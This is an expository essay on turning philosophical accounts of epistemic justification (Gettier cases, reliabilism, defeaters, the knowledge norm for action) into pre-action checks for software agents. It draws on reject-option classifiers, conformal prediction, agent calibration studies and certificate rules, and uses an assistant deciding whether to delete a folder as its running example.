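# Turning epistemic justification into checks that an agent must pass before it acts

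## What justification is, and what a check before acting does

Epistemic justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, and it is a main topic of epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Long's introductory textbook chapter, *Epistemic Justification*, traces the topic to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks what a person needs besides a true belief in order to know something. For most of its history the topic concerned people's opinions, but it has a practical use now that software agents send mail, move money and delete files for their users. An agent that acts on a bad belief can do damage, and testing the belief first is one way to prevent this. A check is a computed test that runs before an act and permits it, refuses it, or calls for more evidence.

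A user asks an assistant program to delete a folder named "drafts-old". The assistant believes that the folder is empty, meaning only that it holds this claim and uses it as a premise. Even if the folder is empty, that alone doesn't make it reasonable to go ahead, because the assistant might have guessed.

### True, justified, known

Suppose the assistant did guess. It took the word "old" to mean that nothing was left inside, and it happened to be right. Its belief is true but unjustified. Long's example of an unjustified belief is that of Kim, who hears that her husband has been in a terrible car accident and believes he is unharmed only because she wants him to be. Even if he is unharmed, she does not know it.

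Now suppose the assistant lists the folder's contents and gets an empty list, but the folder contains a hidden file that the listing command leaves out. If the assistant had no reason to suspect this, its belief that the folder was empty was justified but false. Philosophers who accept that this can happen are called fallibilists, and their view fits common sense. As Long points out, a realistic hallucination could reproduce what you see when you look at a tree, but most people would still say they know there is a tree in front of them.

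*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one example, a company's president has told Smith that Jones will get a certain job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and, without being aware of it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to accept it, but Gettier explains that he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he has never counted. Philosophers call any case with this structure a Gettier case. The assistant would be in one if somebody had swapped the names of two folders overnight, so that its listing described the wrong folder, and the right folder happened to be empty too.

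### Three accounts of justification

Philosophers have not settled what justification consists in. Evidentialists hold that it depends entirely on a person's evidence, meaning the information that indicates to that person what is true. On their view, it is reasonable to believe a claim if the evidence as a whole favours it over its denial, and to suspend judgment if the evidence is evenly balanced. Long imagines a detective who has two equally likely suspects for a one-person crime and declares one of them guilty. We would rightly call him biased. Evidentialism thus treats suspending judgment as a proper response to evidence in its own right, which is useful to anyone designing a program that must sometimes decline to act.

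Process reliabilists hold instead that a belief is justified if it comes from a type of process that produces more true beliefs than false ones. Engineers tend to like this view because they can count errors. But any one process belongs to many types, and reliabilism needs a principled way to pick the type that counts. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. For example, the assistant's belief came from a directory listing, which was also a listing of a network drive and a listing of a network drive during a backup, and these types may have quite different error rates.

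Coherentists compare a person's beliefs to a spider's web, in which each belief is supported by its connections to all the others. The standard objection is that a coherent set of beliefs can conflict with experience. Someone looking straight at a tree could hold a coherent set of beliefs that includes "there is no tree in front of me." Pollock, in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, adds that no reasoner, including a program, could follow a rule that required it to compare each new belief with everything else it believes, because the computation would be too large. Even testing plain consistency by brute force takes a lot of computation, since a hundred yes-or-no claims allow 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of true and false. A program can therefore test coherence only among a few claims that its designer has picked out.

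### Why a rule must use what the reasoner can access

These accounts differ on whether justification depends on anything outside the mind. Internalists say that if two people are mentally exactly alike, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists say that justification can also depend on facts outside the person's mind, such as how reliable a process is. Long illustrates the dispute with Pat, who lives in an ordinary world, and Nat, who has the same experiences because a demon is deceiving him. Under simple reliabilism, Pat's belief that there is a tree is justified and Nat's is not. Many people find that hard to accept, since both have exactly the same information.

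Pollock wants norms that direct reasoning by settling what to believe next, given the reasoner's current state, and he argues that externalism cannot supply them. No reasoner can respond to the actual reliability of its own processes. It can respond to its beliefs about their reliability, but those are internal states, so a rule that appeals to them is internalist. Pollock concludes that reliabilism must be a theory of something else, presumably knowledge. He also allows perceptions and memories as inputs, since they are internal states that a reasoner can use directly, without first forming a belief about them.

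Let *s* be everything a program can read when it decides. If two situations produce the same *s*, any rule computed from *s* gives the same answer in both, or the same probability of each answer if the rule involves chance. Suppose two assistants running the same program hold identical empty listings, one from the live disk and the other from a stored copy that is an hour out of date. If nothing in *s* records the difference, no rule can let the first assistant delete and stop the second. The designer can fix this only by adding to *s*, for example by having the program fetch the time of the listing.

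Designers can still use reliability. They can measure in advance how often stored listings mislead and write that number into the program, which can then read it whether or not it is still correct. They can also judge a finished check by how often it goes wrong. So an externalist standard can be the right one for grading a check, even though the check itself has to run on internal inputs.

### Two senses of "warrant"

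Authors in this field often write "warrant" where others write "justification", but with different meanings. Alvin Plantinga, in *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993), uses it for whatever must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. His own theory is based on proper function. Roughly, the belief must come from faculties whose purpose is to produce true beliefs, which work as they should and are reliable in the kind of environment they were designed for. For Pollock, a belief has warrant if the agent would be justified in holding it after doing all the relevant reasoning it could do from its present state.

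Suppose the assistant has loaded a message and a log entry that together imply its listing came from the wrong server, but has not yet connected them. Its belief based on the listing may be justified for now, but it lacks Pollock's warrant because further thought would overturn it. Suppose instead that the server is faulty and nothing in the assistant's data shows the fault. The belief then has Pollock's warrant, because no further thought would overturn it, but it lacks Plantinga's. A check that has to finish in a second or two can't test for either kind of warrant, and can at best report whether the belief is currently justified.

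### Defeaters

New information can take justification away. Epistemologists call such information a defeater and distinguish two kinds. In Long's example, you see what looks like a red dog in a pet shop. If the salesperson tells you that it is a robot, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that your belief is false. If she tells you that a strong red light is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that your evidence doesn't support your belief. The dog may still be red, but it would look red under that light whatever its colour, so your eyes are no longer good evidence on the point.

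For the assistant, a log showing that someone saved a file to the folder this morning is a rebutting defeater, and news that the listing command omits hidden files is an undercutting one. Undercutting defeaters are harder to program. If the software keeps a single score for "the folder is empty", evidence of a saved file lowers the score. But news about the command is not evidence of any file. To adjust the score for it, the program has to calculate how much of the score came from the listing, which requires a record of which evidence supports which claim.

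Evidentialists don't need to mention defeaters separately, as Long notes, because a person's total evidence already includes them. Reliabilists need an extra clause, because without one, a belief from a reliable process would count as justified even when the person has good reason to think the process is unreliable.

### From belief to action

A belief can be justified and still be too weak to act on. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, propose that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. Much of their evidence comes from how people criticise one another. In one example, Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street, and Sarah tells her she shouldn't have, because she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another, a sous-chef has orders to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. He looks incompetent if he takes it out without knowing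 whether it is done, even if the cake turns out to be perfect. The principle still allows action under uncertainty. A driver at a fork may turn left because the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, provided she knows that it is more likely.

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, objects with a Gettier case. A woman checks the railway's website and leaves her office in time for the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the current timetables with last season's, which also listed an express at 12.20. She does not know that her train will run, but she seems to do nothing wrong in relying on it. Hawthorne and Stanley reply to such cases that the agent breaks the rule but has an excellent excuse, like someone who sincerely asserts something she has every reason to think she knows. Brown answers that this misdescribes the case,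 because the woman is blameless but her reasoning also seems perfectly good. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also argues that people may act on what they do not know.

A check cannot fully enforce the knowledge principle, whoever is right about people. The woman would have seen the same screen if there had been no hacker, so a rule that used only her information could not have stopped her in the hacker case without also stopping her in the other. Hawthorne and Stanley could fairly reply that every norm has this problem, since agents cannot always tell whether they meet its conditions. That reply defends the principle as a standard for judging agents afterwards, but it does not make the principle something an agent can compute before acting.

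Brown also argues that knowledge is sometimes not enough. In her example, a surgeon has examined a patient in the morning and knows which kidney is diseased, but she should still look at the records before she removes it, because a mistake would be so terrible. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, argue instead that high stakes can keep you from knowing. In their example, you are waiting for a train, and a stranger mentions that it stops at Foxboro. If you are on holiday and hardly care, his word is enough for you to know it. If your career depends on reaching Foxboro, his word is not enough, and you should check. Brown would say that you know even in the second case, but need more than knowledge.

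Their argument uses a principle about preference. If you know a claim, and it is rational to prefer one option to another given that claim, then it is rational to prefer that option in fact. In an invented example, the probability that the folder is empty is 0.99. Looking again takes 1 unit of the user's time and shows whether the folder is empty, and deleting a folder with files in it loses the user *L* units. Given that the folder is empty, deleting at once is always better, because looking wastes a unit. Without that assumption, deleting at once has an average loss of 0.01 × *L*. If *L* is 20, the average loss is 0.2, so the assistant should delete. If *L* is 5,000, it is 50, so the assistant should look, and by the principle it does not know that the folder is empty, even though the listing is the same in both cases. More generally, if the folder is empty with probability *q* and looking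 takes *c* units, deleting at once is better only if (1 − *q*)*L* is less than *c*.

Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, argue that whether someone knows a claim can depend on what is at stake for them. They admit that this seems counterintuitive, since people don't seem to lose knowledge by coming to care more about the answer. On their view, a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy knows that it is, but a shipowner who has the same placard and plans to send hundreds of emigrants to sea does not. They defend this by imagining that the owner does know, and that he argues with his son. The son grants that the ship is seaworthy, and even concludes from this that it will return safely from a modest voyage, but he denies that it gives his father any reason to think an inspection a waste of money. They argue that the son's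 position is absurd, because a claim good enough to support the first conclusion is good enough to support the second. It follows that someone who may not act on a claim does not know it.

The argument is good, but there are ways to avoid its conclusion. Fantl and McGrath discuss Richard Foley's alternative, on which high stakes change how much inquiry is responsible but not how rational the belief is. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, later examined whether one could keep the link between knowledge and reasons for action, and use defeaters to explain why stakes seem to matter. The word "stakes" is also imprecise. In the formula above, doubling both the possible loss and the cost of looking does not change the decision. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, argue that defenders of the view usually combine two ideas that do not fit together,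 namely that a shortfall from certainty sometimes affects what one may do and that higher stakes make knowledge harder to get.

A designer can leave much of this open, because all parties agree that the shipowner should inspect his ship. But the code does depend on whether knowledge explains rational action or the reverse. As Hawthorne and Stanley read them, Fantl and McGrath explain the lack of knowledge by the irrationality of acting. Hawthorne and Stanley think the lack of knowledge explains why acting is irrational. If rational action can explain knowledge, a program can compare the downsides of its options without separately estimating what it knows. If the explanation only goes from knowledge to action, the program needs a measure of knowledge that does not already depend on the decision.

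### The check and its two errors

A check is a function *c*(*s*, *a*) that takes the agent's state *s* and a proposed act *a* and returns "permit", "refuse", or "gather more". Papers on software agents also call it a gate or a checkpoint. The act has to be an input because of cases like the shipowner's. The same evidence that the folder is empty may be good enough for moving it to a recycle bin but not for erasing it permanently.

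A check can make two kinds of error. A false permit allows an act when the claim behind it was not justified, and a false refusal stops an act when that claim was justified. Asking for more evidence when there was already enough is also a false refusal, though usually a minor one because the act can still go ahead later. Whether the check made an error depends on the justification for the claim, not on the outcome of the act. If the assistant guesses that the folder is empty and the check lets it delete the folder, that is a false permit even if no file is lost. If the evidence was excellent and a hidden file is lost anyway, the check has made no error, although the user has suffered a loss.

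A check can avoid all false permits by refusing every act, or all false refusals by permitting every act, so neither error rate means much alone and reports should give both. The right balance between them depends on the act. For an irreversible deletion, most users would accept many needless questions.

"Gather more" creates a complication because looking is also an act. Pollock describes how a question that thinking alone cannot answer leads to a goal of getting information, then to a plan, and then to an action, such as glancing at a clock. If the agent had to decide on each such step using beliefs that themselves needed another look, it could never begin. Pollock's solution is a default routine that governs inquiry without prior deliberation. Similarly, a designer needs to give the program a few safe ways of looking, such as listing a folder, that it may use without passing the full check.

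### What the translation does to the concept

Replacing "justified" with a function that returns one of three answers changes the concept, and two twentieth-century accounts differ on what kind of change this is. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap called this kind of change explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. Zoologists did this when they adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales. The new concept should be similar to the old one, though not a perfect match. It should also be exact, fruitful in stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but that it made no sense to call it true or false.

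In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman held the stricter view that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to apply it. Length measured with a rod and length measured with light are then, strictly speaking, two concepts, even where the numbers agree. If "justified" worked this way, it would just mean "passes the check". Two different checks would define two concepts of justification, and a false permit would be impossible by definition, because anything that passed the check would be justified.

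Anyone who counts false permits therefore agrees with Carnap at least in keeping the older concept as a standard that a check can fail to meet. How well a given check meets that standard is an empirical question. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and they study it under the name of construct validity.

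## Requiring a high enough probability

The oldest way to turn justification into a check is to estimate how probable the claim behind an act is, and to permit the act only if that probability passes a threshold. The idea comes from character-reading machines, which could either name a character or reject it. Chow (1957) designed such a machine by giving weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and finding the system that would do best overall. A software agent that can delete a folder or leave it alone has much the same choice.

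### Where the threshold comes from

Say that acting on a true claim gains *G*, acting on a false one loses *L*, and abstaining is worth *A*, all in the same units. If the claim has probability *p*, acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The agent should act when this is more than *A*, which works out as

*p* > (*L* + *A*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to remove the folder "drafts-old", and the probability that the folder is empty is 0.99. We measure outcomes in minutes of the user's time, with abstaining worth 0. Moving the folder to the recycle bin saves 1 minute if it is empty and loses 2 minutes if it isn't, because the user has to restore it. The threshold is 2/3, so the assistant may go ahead. Erasing the folder permanently also saves 1 minute if it is empty, but if there were files inside, the user loses 600 minutes of work. The threshold is then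 600/601, or about 0.998, so 0.99 is not enough. Erasing at 0.99 would lose the user about 5 minutes on average.

The threshold also depends on the value of abstaining, *A*. If an upload will fail unless the assistant erases the folder first, and the failure wastes 30 minutes, then *A* is −30 and the threshold drops to 570/601, about 0.95. The assistant should then erase the folder on the same evidence. If abstaining means asking the user first, the formula gives the same rule as in the earlier example, where the assistant could look again before deleting.

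Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit a later paper by Chow (1970) with the standard version of this model, now known as the reject option. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1, and a rejection a loss of *c*. Putting *G* = 0, *L* = 1 and *A* = −*c* into the formula gives a threshold of 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where *c* is 0.2. A program that classifies items as "yes" or "no" will answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the program only has to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on.

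Chow assumed that the designer has the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they are usually unknown. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. Estimation errors do the most harm where the stakes are highest. To tell a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.998, the assistant's designer has to distinguish ten mistakes in a thousand from two.

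A designer can also choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests for language models state a confidence target in their instructions and set the penalty for wrong answers accordingly. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a target of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). The paper gives a penalty of 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. It also gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model would do best to answer whenever it was more than two-thirds sure.

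### Fewer errors or more answers

Often nobody can put numbers on the costs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Its method lets the user choose an error rate instead of specifying costs. The paper defines a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier plus a rule for when it answers. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

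The method starts with a trained neural network and takes its highest output for each image as a confidence score. It then tries different thresholds on a sample of labelled images and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate for each one. It looks for the threshold that answers as many cases as possible while keeping this bound below the target. The score doesn't have to be a real probability, as long as answers with higher scores are less often wrong.

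They tried this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective classifier answered 79% of about 5,000 test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those it answered. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%. If the network's usual error rate held on these images, nearly three-quarters of the roughly 1,070 answers withheld at the 1% target would have been right.

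Franc and colleagues later proved that the best rule has the same form whether the designer fixes the penalty for abstaining, the error rate or the coverage. In all three versions, the program ranks cases by their expected loss and abstains on those above a cut-off, but the designer finds the cut-off differently in each. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the usual way of showing errors and coverage together, which is to plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected.

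### Asking when more than one action remains

A robot that follows instructions often has several possible actions to choose from. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a check for this situation. KnowNo was an early use of conformal prediction with a language model that plans. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases.

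In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses one of the five by letter, and the program reads the probability the model gives to each letter. Suppose it gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.10 to the other three options combined.

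The model's probabilities are not reliable as they stand, so the designers calibrate them beforehand. They collect 400 situations and label the right option in each. Each situation's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores from low to high. To have the right option in the set 85% of the time, they take the 341st score, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new situation contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. Both bowls are in the set, so the robot asks the user which one to take. If the user had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given that option a probability of 0.9, it would have been the only option in the set and the robot would have gone ahead.

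The 85% comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. However, the 85% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have drawn, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of such sets.

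In an office kitchen, the robot's plans were right in 62% of trials without help and in 87% with KnowNo, which asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added up the model's probabilities until they reached a fixed total, had to ask in 81% of trials to match that accuracy. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards some letters, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the rate of asking rose to 86%. The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

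The 85% guarantee is also a loose limit on false permits, because it applies to all trials together, including those in which the robot asks for help. A robot that asks in 67% of trials acts alone in the other 33%. The guarantee allows failures in 15% of trials, and if all of them occurred when the robot acted alone, nearly half of its unaided actions would be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's target applies only to the cases that the program answers, so it is closer to what someone worried about false permits needs.

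### How well agents' confidence predicts their errors

A language model can also output its confidence as a number. Two properties make this number useful for a check: calibration, which means that the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80%, and discrimination, which means that successes get higher numbers than failures. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but that number doesn't help in deciding which actions to stop.

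Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for the probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish success from failure better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, even though the agent had less information, but the differences were not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work. Using the agents' own estimates in the threshold formula would permit many acts that fail.

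Some of this overconfidence comes from training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward based only on whether the answer is right does nothing to discourage guessing and often makes calibration worse. They add a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's true rate of being right. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, its average penalty is 0.21 if it states a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1. Models trained this way became more accurate and better calibrated.

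Most of this work concerns single answers, but an agent's early mistake can also spoil every later step. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) therefore collect confidence signals along the agent's whole run, train a simple model to turn them into one probability, and report better calibration. But a score fitted to complete runs can't be used to stop an email that the agent sends halfway through, unless the designer also fits it to unfinished runs.

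*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the stated confidence became a usable early signal of failure, and the agents did no worse at the tasks. But they had learned only which tasks they would fail, not which attempts at a task would fail. Their confidence is therefore useful for deciding whether to give them a task, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular action, such as a deletion, is safe. The agents were also small by current standards, and the results from a simulated web shop were inconclusive because the agents succeeded too rarely.

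Good confidence estimates only help if something acts on them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests whether models do this without an outside check. The experimenters first recorded a model's confidence on four-option questions that it had to answer. They then let it abstain, changed its internal activations while it chose, and finally told it to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold. According to the paper, a model abstains by comparing a confidence signal with a threshold, with some randomness in the choice. If so, some models already follow a rough version of Chow's rule.

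Abstaining is harder for an agent than for a model answering quiz questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should refrain from acting, gives two reasons. The agent may discover the problem only by using its tools, and by then it may have done something it can't undo. The benchmark pairs tasks so that an agent has to get both acting and abstaining right, which makes it possible to detect agents that just refuse a lot. On one task where the agent should have abstained, leading models behaved in four different ways, only one of which counted as a success.

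The evidence so far supports calibrating an agent's confidence against outcomes and then using it to sort tasks into safer and riskier ones, but not treating it as a probability precise enough for a threshold of 0.998.

### When a probable claim is not justified

A high probability might not be enough to justify a belief, even if the probability is perfectly accurate. In *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), the philosopher Henry Kyburg set out what became known as the lottery paradox. If you hold one of 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery with one winner, the probability that your ticket will lose is 0.999, but most people would say you aren't entitled to claim flatly before the draw that it will lose. If you later read in a newspaper that it lost, you are entitled to say so, even if the newspaper misprints more than one result in a thousand. So a belief can be better justified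 than another belief that is more probable.

Courts have a similar problem with purely statistical evidence. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission, with no other evidence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, and civil courts normally require only a probability above 0.5. Yet it seems plainly unjust for him to lose. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem, because if only 10 people had paid, the probability would be 0.99 and there would still be no evidence about him in particular.

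The assistant could be in the organisers' position. Suppose that 99.9% of the folders in a company whose names end in "-old" are empty, and that a directory listing is wrong 1% of the time. The statistic alone passes the threshold of 0.998 for permanent erasure, but the listing alone does not. A check based only on these numbers would let the assistant erase a folder it had never opened, but not one it had looked into and found empty. Many users would want the reverse, since the statistic would be the same even if this folder were full.

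Some philosophers reply that a belief needs only a high enough probability to be justified. Richard Foley named this view the Lockean thesis, after John Locke, and defended it. On this view, you are justified in believing that your ticket will lose, and the reluctance to say so must come from something else, such as the thought that someone's ticket must win. The courtroom case allows a similar reply. If the statistic were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect a second time from the 499 who paid. A court may refuse to allow that because it is unfair, even if it accepts that each spectator probably didn't pay.

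The lottery is also less of a problem for action than for belief. If someone offers you one cent for a ticket that could win $5,000, the belief that it will lose doesn't justify selling it. The threshold formula gives the same result, because with a gain of 1 cent and a loss of 500,000 cents the threshold is 0.999998. A designer who calculates the threshold from the possible gain and loss can therefore accept much of the Lockean reply for claims about folders. If relying on the statistic leads to fewer lost files than relying on the listing, the user seems to have little to complain about. The reply is weaker when the claim is about a person. If a bank's agent froze a customer's account because 99% of accounts from some district were fraudulent, it would treat an honest customer the way the organisers treat the spectators who paid.

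### Twenty claims at 95%

A plan usually depends on many claims, and each can pass the threshold while the plan as a whole does not. If a plan depends on twenty independent claims with a probability of 0.95 each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and on average one of them is false. If the claims are not independent, the probability that all are true could be anything from 0, if exactly one claim is always false, to 0.95, if the claims are always all true or all false together. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each claim that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 0.999, but the claims can't all be true.

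Kyburg and Foley accept this and give up the principle that someone who is justified in believing each of several claims is justified in believing them all together. Their position has some support, since a historian may have good reason to believe every sentence in her long book and still be sure that it contains a mistake. But most people constantly reason from several beliefs at once, and a Lockean has to explain when they are justified in doing so.

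Software should test the whole plan as well as its parts. For the twenty independent claims to have a 95% chance of all being true, each must have a probability of about 99.74%. Ren and colleagues avoid multiplying probabilities by calibrating on whole sequences of actions. They score each sequence by the lowest probability that the model assigned to the right option at any step, and set the cut-off from those scores, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, they aimed for 75% and the plans were right in 76% of 50 trials. The robot had to ask for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

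### Which cases the error rate comes from

All these methods learn their error rates from past cases, so someone must decide which cases count. This is the generality problem for reliabilism, applied to calibration data. Suppose that of 1,000 past directory listings, 900 were of local disks and 100 of network drives, and that 9 of the local listings and 30 of the network listings were wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9%, which would satisfy a designer who wanted 95% accuracy. But an assistant about to delete a folder on a network drive is relying on a kind of listing that is wrong 30% of the time.

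Calibrating separately on network drives would make the calibration data more similar to the case being decided, but narrower classes provide less evidence. For example, the drive may also be in the middle of a backup, and the data may contain only three such cases. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee applies to new cases from the same source as the calibration data and holds only on average over that source.

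A high score is especially misleading for a case unlike anything in the data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* therefore distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, where two answers are both plausible, from rejection for novelty, where the case is unlike the training examples. A program that has learned only how answers depend on inputs can detect ambiguity, but to detect novelty it also needs a model of what its inputs normally look like. Such a model catches some cases where the calibration data don't apply, but someone still has to decide how unusual a case must be before the program rejects it.

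Some philosophers accept that reliability is what matters and ask how people could have good reason to believe that a system is reliable. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) answer with computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if it comes from a reliable computational process and the person can give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They name four sources of such reasons: tests that the program is correct and fits the world, tests of whether its results survive small changes, its record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

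Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that this leaves out the human user. When a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system will be more careful. The same output is then part of an unreliable process for the beginner and a reliable one for the more knowledgeable user. Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

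They also argue that the threshold for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes, as on the view that stakes affect knowledge. Most users can't assess a system themselves, so they will need independent certifiers, who will need developers to list the main design choices and known problems. These additions are sensible, and naming the user and the use answers part of the generality problem, but whoever counts the errors must still decide which buildings, kinds of radiation and officers to include. The theory also doesn't apply directly to an agent that acts alone, because it is about what people are justified in believing.

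### When "undetermined" is mandatory

A designer who finds that the program abstains too often can lower the threshold so that it answers more cases on the same evidence. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a rule that forbids this for public statements on serious matters. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can show a certificate, meaning a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. If the certificates support neither side, or both, the system must answer "undetermined".

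For a number, the rule uses a sound bound, which is an interval certain to contain the true value under stated assumptions. The system may say that the value reaches the threshold only if the lower end of the interval does, and may deny it only if the upper end is below the threshold. In Jülich's invented example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. One condition is that he received at least $500,000. The first records put the payments between $300,000 and $800,000, so the answer on this point is "undetermined". After a congressional inquiry, new records put them between $760,000 and $840,000, so this condition is met. The chatbot asserts corruption only once there are also adequate grounds for every other condition, including a finding that the payments were made in exchange for the leases.

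A probability check could have given an answer sooner. If every value between $300,000 and $800,000 is equally likely, the probability that the payments reached $500,000 is 0.6, so a designer who set the threshold at 0.55 would get a "yes" from the first records. Jülich objects that calibration and conformal guarantees describe a class of cases, while a citizen who has to rely on a verdict about one person needs grounds for that verdict. Such a guarantee can be part of a certificate, but only if the rules set in advance state a sound way to infer the claim from it.

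Unlike a threshold, the rule gives the answer "undetermined" for a lottery ticket before the draw, however many tickets there are, because no bound shows that the ticket will lose. The same is true of the spectator at the rodeo. If the assumptions hold, twenty claims that each follow from sound bounds are all true together, so error doesn't accumulate as the plan gets longer. The drawback is that the assistant abstains more often. If it can establish only that the folder contains between zero and three files, it has to answer "undetermined" even when zero has a probability of 0.99.

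Jülich also proves that a system cannot, in general, do without the third answer if every "yes" or "no" must be certified. A system that always gave a certified "yes" or "no" would need a procedure for deciding every case, and often none exists. The designer must then issue some verdicts without certificates, treat a lack of proof as disproof, exclude the hard cases, or accept "undetermined". Somebody still has to set the $500,000, the kinds of record that count and the range of questions covered, and these choices affect how often the system abstains. Jülich warns that a low rate of "undetermined" may only mean that someone has narrowed the range. He wants these choices published and open to challenge, whereas an engineer can change a threshold without telling anyone.

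His rule covers what a system may say, but an agent must also act. He gives the example of a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline when the system has answered "undetermined". The office can't tell from that answer alone whether to wait, pass the case to someone else or follow a presumption. It needs a separate rule for that, and one way to write it is to return to the downsides of acting, being wrong and doing nothing.

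## Requiring that the evidence settle the claim

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a probability can set a stricter test, under which the agent may act only if its evidence rules out every way the claim could be false. Jülich's rule applies this test to public statements. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, applies it to any claim, and since the 1980s computer scientists have used that logic to work out what information the machines in a network need before they act.

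### Knowledge as truth in every possible state

An agent starts with a list of all the states the world could be in. When it observes something, it can cross off the states that could not have produced that observation. The agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every remaining state. If the claim is false in all of them, the agent knows that the claim is false. Otherwise, the claim is open.

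Suppose the assistant lists the folder "drafts-old" with a command that leaves out hidden files, and the list is empty. The folder could be empty or could hold only hidden files, so the assistant doesn't know that it is empty, even if it is. If the assistant lists the folder again with hidden files included and the list is still empty, that rules out the second possibility, and the assistant knows the folder is empty.

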